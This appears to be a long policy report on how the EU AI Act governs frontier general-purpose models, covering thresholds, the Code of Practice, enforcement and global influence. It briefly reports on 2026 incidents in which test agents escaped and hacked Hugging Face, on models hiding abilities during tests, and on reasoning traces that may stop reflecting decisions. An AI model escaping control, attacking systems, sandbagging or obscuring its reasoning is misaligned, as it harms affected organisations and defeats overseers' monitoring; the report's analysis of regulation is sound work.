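It is worse for a threshold to miss a dangerous model than to waste money and attention by catching too many models. Better training methods are only one way a dangerous model could be missed. A distilled model can inherit much of the skill of its larger teacher, whose training does not count towards the distilled model's total. Models also tend to do better when they can spend longer on a problem, but compute spent after release does not count. A specialised model for designing proteins could be dangerous if misused, but Chapter V would not cover it because it is not general-purpose.

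Recital 111 of the Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability (Future of Life Institute copy), and the guidelines call it an imperfect proxy. Its practical advantage is that a developer knows the number before training starts, whereas test results exist only afterwards. The threshold also spares small firms. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model above it costs tens of millions of euros. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can rebut, and the Commission can also designate other models.

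This reply deals better with the models that the threshold wrongly includes than with those it misses. A company that thinks its model is harmless has every reason to say so, while one whose model is more capable than its compute suggests has no such reason to come forward. Under Article 51, the second company already has the systemic-risk duties if its model matches the most advanced ones. But under the guidelines, only compute currently triggers notification, so the Commission has to discover the model for itself.

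Raising the number would also have a drawback. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so last year's leading models can drop out of the category although they are no less dangerous than before. The Commission argues that society may adapt to a given level of capability, for example by fixing the software flaws that such models can find. This is plausible for hacking, but less so for help with biological weapons, where defences such as vaccines can take years to prepare.

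### The Code of Practice as a procedure

Article 55 takes up less than a page. The Code of Practice explains in detail how a developer can comply with it. Independent experts drafted the Code over about nine months, and its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risk. That chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has ten commitments, which together work roughly as follows.

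A developer first writes a *safety and security framework*, a standing document on how it will assess and limit systemic risk in all its models. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model above the threshold. According to the law firm Kennedys, the framework must cover models in development as well as those on sale. It also sets when the developer will run quick extra tests, for example whenever training compute has grown by a certain amount.

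For each model, the developer then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down
- help with large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks
- *harmful manipulation*, the deliberate distortion of what large numbers of people believe or do

The developer must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

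The developer then evaluates the model, which might involve question sets, simulated break-ins, or experiments that compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model. Testers must make a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do, because a criminal would. They must also consider whether the model is hiding its abilities during the test. The developer uses these results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

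The Code also requires independent *external evaluators*. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception matters because such evaluators are scarce. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the field is still developing and that its methods may be inconsistent at first. Outside testing also carries a risk, since the firm Irregular had worked on the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents in 2026.

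The procedure leads to the *acceptance decision*, in which the developer compares the model with the levels of risk defined in its framework. These levels are based on measurable capabilities. One might be the point at which a model could guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. The developer allows a margin for error and may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, and then assess it again. Because developers set the levels themselves, a company with lenient levels can follow the Code and still release a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

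The developer sets out its reasoning in a *model report*, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model reaches the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it within 15 working days. The report describes the model, justifies the acceptance decision and includes the external evaluators' findings. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report at least every six months.

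*Security* means protecting the model against theft, since a thief could run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer names the attackers it intends to keep out, who must include outside criminals and its own employees. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased parameters and preventing unauthorised network access among the measures that follow from this goal. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can download, because stealing it would gain the thief little.

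Somebody inside the company also has to be responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code separates four roles. Some people are responsible for managing the risks, others support and monitor that work, others check it independently, and the company's leadership oversees all of it. The report focuses on these roles because they most need clarification.

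Finally, the Code turns the duty to report incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
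| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on 20 July 2026, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July. Whether the deadline applied depends on how far the Act covers a model its developer never meant to release.

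### Who signed, and who did not

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. No Chinese developer of leading models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its practices fit the Code.

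Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared, that it would not sign it, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in its detail. Article 55 of the Act, for example, requires evaluation but does not mention outside evaluators. But the Code is voluntary, and a company that dislikes its methods may propose others.

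xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the rules would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. Google signed everything while complaining that the Code might slow down European AI and expose trade secrets. The companies' public objections therefore had less to do with dangerous capabilities than with copyright, secrecy and delay.

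Signing the Code of Practice does not change a company's legal obligations. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, and the guidelines suggest comparing its measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more questions from the Commission. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count compliance with it in their favour when setting a fine.

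CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that following the Code gives developers a presumption of conformity. The guidelines, however, reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, which do not yet exist for these models. Until they do, the guidelines treat the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance.

### No licence and no approval before training

Under the AI Act, a developer does not need a regulator's approval to release a model, whereas a drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine in the EU. The developer notifies the Commission that it is training a large model, but Articles 51 to 55 do not allow the Commission to forbid the training run. The developer sends the model report by the time of release, does not have to wait for a reply, and decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can intervene afterwards by requesting information, imposing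 fines or ordering the developer to withdraw the model.

A regulator that had to approve every model before release would need testers as skilled as the developers' own, and its delays could keep European customers waiting months for access. Officials might also share the blame for whatever went wrong with a model they had approved. But checking after release only makes sense if most of the harm comes after release. Someone can steal a model during training, and a model in testing can do damage, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. Early notification helps a little, because the AI Office can start asking questions before the model exists.

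### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model long before anyone else can. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Employees may use an unreleased model to write software, look for security flaws or help train its successor, and some models never leave the company. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, expressly covers risks from internal use, but the AI Act does not mention them expressly. Pistillo, who works at the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers them.

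A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU fairly clearly has duties before release. Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks from a model's development, and the European Commission's guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. The guidelines also treat everything the same developer later makes from that run as the same model, so a company that sells one version in the EU can have duties for a more powerful version that it does not release.

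It is much harder to tell whether the rules cover a model that its developer never intends to release. Chapter V applies to providers who place models on the EU market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives these provisions their ordinary reading, that they cover only models that reach the EU market. The guidelines are somewhat broader and also treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

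Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The European Commission took the same position in its 2024 answers to common questions. However, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty that no article contains.

Apollo Research argues that the duty follows from the articles themselves. Companies usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions before using it, and the Act applies to systems that a provider puts into service, even for its own use. In Apollo's view, once the system is in service, the model inside it counts as placed on the market. This argument is weaker for systems used only outside the EU, because the definition of putting into service covers own use "in the Union". If only engineers in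 California use the system, on American servers, it is doubtful that anyone has put it into service in Europe.

Pistillo proposes applying the Act only once the company starts to use the model, not during earlier research and testing. A model that the company built and uses solely for scientific research would remain exempt. Even this fairly broad reading might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a test. The Act might still apply because the guidelines interpret "model" broadly. If OpenAI's unreleased model came from the same main training run as one that it sells in Europe, the duties for the released model would cover both. The unreleased model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish that they came from the same run.

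Whether Article 55 applies to a model kept in the United States will matter more as developers use AI to build AI. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and a model report has to describe how the developer has used the model to develop others. But the report is due only when a model reaches the market. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Until it does, a developer that keeps its most capable model in the United States can reasonably argue that Article 55 does not apply to that model.

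## How the EU enforces its rules on advanced models

Developers can release a general-purpose model in the EU without permission, so the EU's control depends on what the European Commission can find out and order after release. In the first year that developers' duties applied, the Commission could only ask them to cooperate. In May 2026, for example, it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to models that are unusually good at finding software flaws. OpenAI was offering access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the talks with Anthropic about Mythos were less advanced after four or five meetings (Sharecast News, 2026).

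Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access. Stan notes that the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered.

### From a request to a fine

The Commission's mildest power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other evidence of compliance, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering. It can also fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers.

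Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if its scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk. The AI Office can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Testers may get access to the model's source code, its parameters and the servers it runs on, with at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. Otherwise the developer could see what they were looking for and prepare the model for the next test.

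The developer has some protection at this stage. The Commission must state in its decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. The developer can object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent. In judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts between the expert and AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own servers would mean cutting off European customers. A recall would achieve little with an open model that people have already downloaded.

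Before requesting measures, the Commission can hold a *structured dialogue* with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. If a developer breaks its promise, the Commission may reopen the case.

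If waiting could cause serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission needs only evidence that shows a breach at first sight. Interim measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could in principle block a release.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer may see the documents behind the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file,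 apart from the Commission's internal documents, but may not share those secrets with the developer. The developer can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The five years restart whenever it takes a step such as requesting information, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that one therefore has to look at the individual model as well as the company. Developers replace their leading models so often that the extra time mostly benefits older ones.

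### Who can raise an alarm

The *Scientific Panel* consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. It can send the Commission a *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model, or to designate it as posing systemic risk even if its developer has not notified the Commission. The Commission therefore does not have to rely on developers for warnings, but the panel's members have no inspection powers.

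Some panel members have taken public positions on enforcement. Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter asking the Commission to make full use of its powers, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, runs The Future Society, a non-profit that helped write a similar letter in November. Panel members can be appointed as evaluators without a further selection procedure. A developer might well complain if either tested its model, but the independence test in the implementing regulation covers ties to AI companies, not opinions about them.

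The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels that people outside the panel can use. Only one accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or company | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
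| Downstream channel | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Breaches by the model's developer | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a developer | Models, and systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |

The whistleblower tool opened in November 2025 and takes reports from employees, contractors and shareholders in any official EU language (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It may prove the most useful of the three for systemic risk, since only insiders are likely to know about a model the company has not released.

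National authorities do not supervise the models themselves. They enforce the bans and transparency duties for most AI *systems*, but not for those the Digital Omnibus assigned to the AI Office. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems used by the EU's own institutions.

Governments had until August 2025 to appoint these national authorities, but sixteen countries had still not finished in November 2026, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only provisional choices. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start legal proceedings against these countries. The delay does not affect the duties of OpenAI or Google as model developers, but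 it could leave no authority supervising products that other companies build on their models.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission used its new powers for the first time on 24 August, when the AI Office sent out what it called "simple" requests for information. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions on safety went to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close contact with several of them. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by an AI, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

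Other requests, about copyright, went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about it. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than thirty companies had received requests of one kind or the other, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Euractiv's account suggests that most of them were asked about copyright. The recipients included Chinese companies, and by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, as Arab48 reports. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

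OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that both companies were among those that had received formal information requests. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen listed the same topics as the August requests covered, so it is unclear whether the requests she confirmed were new.

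The requests made public a dispute over whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. Some lawyers think it does not apply to a model that is not yet on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responded that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

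This approach is sensible for a safety law, but it fits the text of the Act poorly because an escaped test model has not been placed on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer the questions without accepting that the Act covers such models, so the issue may stay unsettled until the Commission tries to impose a measure or a fine.

In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If that text stops reflecting how the model reaches its decisions, a developer could miss the early signs of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

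In late November the Commission was still gathering information, and by early December there was no public sign of an evaluation, an order or a fine against a model developer. Four months is not long by the Commission's standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. On its help site, the Commission also calls informal technical talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if talks are not sufficient.

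### Is the AI Office up to the job?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that favours stricter enforcement, wants at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the two teams' combined size.

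The European Commission's AI Office supervises some very large companies. Alphabet alone has an annual turnover above €300 billion, and developers can offer the few people who know how to test frontier models far more money than the Commission can. In July, the AI Office also became responsible for supervising some AI systems.

Unlike the EU, the UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and depends on agreements with companies. But it was built around technical researchers from the start, having grown out of a task force that the British government funded with £100 million in 2023. The EU needs more of this kind of expertise to use its legal powers well.

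The Commission is trying to bring that expertise in from outside. It says it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser and invited bids for technical work that includes testing AI agents. It has also engaged researchers from METR, 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* reports, citing *Politico*. METR staff also took part in the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, an example of how regulators and developers often turn to the same few organisations in this small field.

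Staff numbers matter less if the AI Office concentrates on the handful of companies with the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, recommends to Soares. About 70 people can probably read a few companies' reports closely, but they would find it much harder to evaluate several models at once while preparing a case that would stand up in court.

Most of the Commission's information, from compute estimates to incident reports, comes from the companies, and a larger staff would not by itself change that. Fines for misleading answers give companies a reason to be accurate, but the Commission has to notice an error before it can impose one. Evaluating a model can reveal a capability that the developer missed or left out, but it reveals much less about how much compute the training used. The AI Office would have to work that out from records of chips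 and running time, which the developer also keeps.

The summer of 2026 gave some grounds for distrusting AI companies. Google stayed silent about its incident, and El Cronista's *AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms* quotes a coalition of scientists, lawmakers and campaigners as saying that outside researchers, rather than the AI companies, discovered breaches in Australia's public health system. But no regulator would have found Anthropic's incidents as quickly as the company did.

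### The open letter to the European Council

In November, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the European Council asking for full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that systemic risk changed dramatically in 2026, as Mythos and other models became capable of dangerous cyberattacks and as AI systems that had escaped control attacked European computers.

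The letter asks the Commission to follow up its requests for information with every further step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also calls for the EU to be able to check developers' claims, for instance about compute and test results, instead of relying on their declarations. It asks EU leaders to back an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. According to the letter, European companies would benefit from these measures.

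The demand for independent checks is the more persuasive of the two enforcement requests, because it addresses the weakness in the system and would be useful even if the Commission never fined anyone. A promise to use every power is harder to justify in advance, because the right response depends on the companies' answers. The claim about attacks on European computers also needs more public evidence, since the Commission was still asking in November where the EU had been affected.

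Supporters of early action reply that companies will judge the law by its first few cases, and will put less effort into complying if they learn that a polite answer ends the matter. Touzet expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Christoph similarly thinks that binding commitments could work well if they are specific, but would show a reluctance to confront companies if they are vague.

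### The case against heavier enforcement

Companies have mostly attacked the rules and said less about how the AI Office should enforce them. In July 2025, European companies requested a two-year pause that would have covered general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports that 59 founders and scientists, including the heads of DeepL and ElevenLabs, asked for binding cuts to red tape in November 2026, though they focused mainly on funding for European AI rather than leniency for OpenAI.

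European businesses are also divided on this. After the Hugging Face attack, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had responded with silence. Small companies that build on other people's models have good reason to want those models supervised.

Two arguments for restraint are stronger than the general complaint about red tape. The first is that the methods for testing frontier models are immature, so a developer could lose access to the European market because of a test that other experts would reject. The second is that giving outsiders access to a model's parameters creates more opportunities for criminals or foreign governments to steal them. The implementing regulation requires experts to follow security protocols, but a breach at the AI Office or one of its contractors would cause the kind of harm the law is meant to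 prevent.

Heavy fines could also make companies less open. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents and then received formal questions. A company that expects a fine of hundreds of millions of euros might investigate less thoroughly, or let its lawyers write the report. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but a company that stays silent can be punished only if someone finds out. The Commission could reduce this problem by imposing much lower fines on companies that disclose incidents promptly.

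American pressure also makes enforcement riskier for the Commission. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Withdrawing a leading model would also hurt the European businesses that have built products on it. A first serious case is therefore most likely to end in binding commitments, which would be useful only if the AI Office could check that the developer was keeping them.

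## Whether EU rules shape AI outside Europe

If OpenAI or Google promised the Commission to test its models more thoroughly, it would have to decide whether to keep the promise everywhere or only in Europe. EU laws on chemicals, toys and personal data have changed products well beyond the EU. The law professor Anu Bradford named this phenomenon in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and argued that the EU can export its standards without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. A strong Brussels effect for frontier AI would give other countries some of the benefits of an international agreement without the negotiations.

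### How European rules spread

The Brussels effect works through the market. A manufacturer changes its product to sell it in the EU, then finds it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere than to make two. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* distinguishes this process from treaties, which governments agree to adopt, and from coercion, in which a government threatens sanctions. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of Bradford's later book, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation.

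Bradford's theory has five conditions:

- the market is too large for companies to give up
- its regulators have the expertise and powers to write good rules and enforce them
- the rules are stricter than those elsewhere
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers (investors can take their capital to another country)
- separate versions for different markets are difficult or expensive to make

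Researchers call it a *de facto* Brussels effect when companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide, and a *de jure* effect when other legislatures pass similar laws. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, had both effects after 2018. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58% of popular websites gave users in the United States the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. It also counts six countries that had already adopted similar laws, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand.

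Some critics dislike the Brussels effect even where it occurs. ITIF, a Washington think tank, objects in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that countries copy EU rules to keep access to the European market, although their citizens had no say in those rules and local conditions may be quite different.

### The 2022 forecast for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They split a company's decision into two steps. The company first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving under the new rules. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its EU version elsewhere too. In simplified form, it will do so if

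R₁ − C₁ > R₂ − C₂ − D

where R₁ is the revenue from selling the EU version outside the EU and C₁ the extra cost of compliance there. R₂ and C₂ are the same amounts for a version that ignores EU rules, and D is the cost of developing and maintaining that second version.

Suppose a developer could earn €10 billion outside the EU by selling a separate version that ignores EU rules, or €9.9 billion by selling its EU version there. Running the EU version in compliance would cost €50 million more, leaving €9.85 billion. If maintaining the separate version costs €200 million, that option leaves €9.8 billion, so the developer sells the EU version everywhere. If maintaining it costs €100 million, that option leaves €9.9 billion, so the developer makes more money by selling two versions.

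Whether EU rules shape AI outside Europe depends a good deal on how early in development the European and non-European versions of a product have to diverge. To follow a rule about training data only in Europe, a company might have to train two models. A rule that a chatbot must introduce itself as a machine requires only a line of text, which the company can show only to users in Europe.

The forecast therefore varied from one part of the proposal to another:

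| Part of the proposal | Would companies apply it worldwide? | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Likely | August 2028 |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausibly | December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | August 2025 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some, perhaps weakly | August 2026 |
| Banned practices | Mostly not | February 2025 for the original bans |

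Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's requirements for high-risk systems might become the international "gold standard" for other legislatures. They expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy the rules to some extent, and thought China was more likely to do so than the US federal government. They also thought American states might follow the EU, especially California, which already had a privacy law similar to the GDPR.

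Nobody can yet test the most confident of these predictions, because the high-risk duties have not started. There is now some evidence on the more tentative prediction about general-purpose models.

### Do developers apply the EU's rules worldwide?

Some duties in the Code of Practice are hard to carry out for Europe alone. A developer that protects a model's parameters against theft is protecting the same file that serves customers in Brazil and Japan. If testing shows that the model can help someone make a pathogen, that finding applies wherever the model is offered. But the developer can still limit a safeguard to its European service, and it sends the model report to the AI Office rather than to the Brazilian government.

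It is much less clear that the Code caused developers to do these things. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules by another Washington think tank, cites Oxford researchers who found that developers' own safety frameworks largely matched the Code. In May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, leading companies had promised to write such frameworks. The Code's drafters could build on these frameworks, so the two may match because the drafters followed the companies.

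It is also unclear whether EU rules influenced Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos. Mondaq notes that EU guidance on systemic risk suggests giving access only to selected partners, as Anthropic did. Anthropic said it limited the release to reduce misuse and give cybersecurity systems time to adapt, and it might have done the same without the AI Act.

The public summaries of training data are better evidence, because developers publish them to comply with Article 53 and anyone worldwide can read them. AIAL, a Dublin research group, reviewed them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found the summaries hard to locate and gave most of them a C for transparency. No developer had listed the websites it collected data from, although the template includes a request for them. A photographer in Kenya would learn little from the summaries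 about whether a company trained a model on her pictures.

Most Chinese developers do not seem to have complied even in Europe. AIAL found a summary only from MiniMax, and not from others with recent models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, though it may have missed some. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected a weaker effect on Chinese companies, which mostly sold at home or already had separate products for other markets. This is less true now that people around the world download these companies' models.

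Meta's decision on whether to publish the parameters of its newest model, Muse Wonder, could affect every market, because a developer cannot really confine a freely downloadable model to one continent. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reports that Meta had not said in October whether it would publish them, and that publication could reduce the documentation it owes the AI Office. But the AI Act probably gives Meta little reason to publish, because the exemption from that documentation does not cover models with systemic risk, and Muse Wonder would probably count as one if it matches the leading models, as Meta claims.

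### Separate versions and late releases

In September 2026 Apple launched a new version of its assistant Siri, but not on iPhones, iPads or watches in the EU. According to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*, Apple had not given its exact reasons, and an analyst attributed the delay to a conflict between Apple's closed systems and EU rules. The restriction does not apply in the UK, though the new Siri is also unavailable in China. Apple has thus kept its design for most of the world and offered less in the EU, the opposite of what the Brussels effect predicts.

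Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as products that had reached Europe late or had not yet arrived, and blamed European regulation for the delays. All these cases date from before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

The most systematic evidence is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from GovAI, the research centre where Anderljung was head of policy when he co-wrote the 2022 forecast. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. For Meta, the EU figure was about 26%. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the most capable model available, although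 programmers in the EU could use it from the first day.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases in the two markets mainly to regulation, above all to data-protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The comparison with the UK supports this, because the UK has similar data-protection law and no AI Act. Euronews (2026) reports that technology companies often name the AI Act among their reasons for delays, but these companies have an interest in blaming a law they want to weaken. GovAI's report has not had formal peer review, and its data end before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

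In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU. They offered some other models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to selected users. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports in its title a three-month wait for one of these restricted models.

American security policy has sometimes been a greater obstacle than EU law. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic shut them off for everyone because it could not reliably exclude foreign nationals, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The Brussels effect is supposed to work the same way, with one government's rule changing a product worldwide because the company cannot separate its customers. Siegmann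 and Anderljung had thought such a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect American rules to be stricter than the EU's.

### Have other legislatures copied the AI Act?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and South Korea and Japan have general AI laws. These laws differ greatly in what they require.

| Law | Who has duties | What they must publish or report | Maximum penalty | Start |
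|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers that meet the same compute and revenue criteria | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
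| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework; incidents on California's deadlines; a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Providers of "high-impact" and generative AI; developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | Notices to users and labels on AI-made content; risk assessments of the largest models | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026 |
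| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Companies in general, which must cooperate with government policy | No fixed reports | None | September 2025 |

Like the Code of Practice, all three state laws require a written safety framework, an assessment of dangerous capabilities and measures to reduce the risks. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline also matches the longest of the four in the Code. Yet CSIS concludes that these similarities probably do not come from a Brussels effect.

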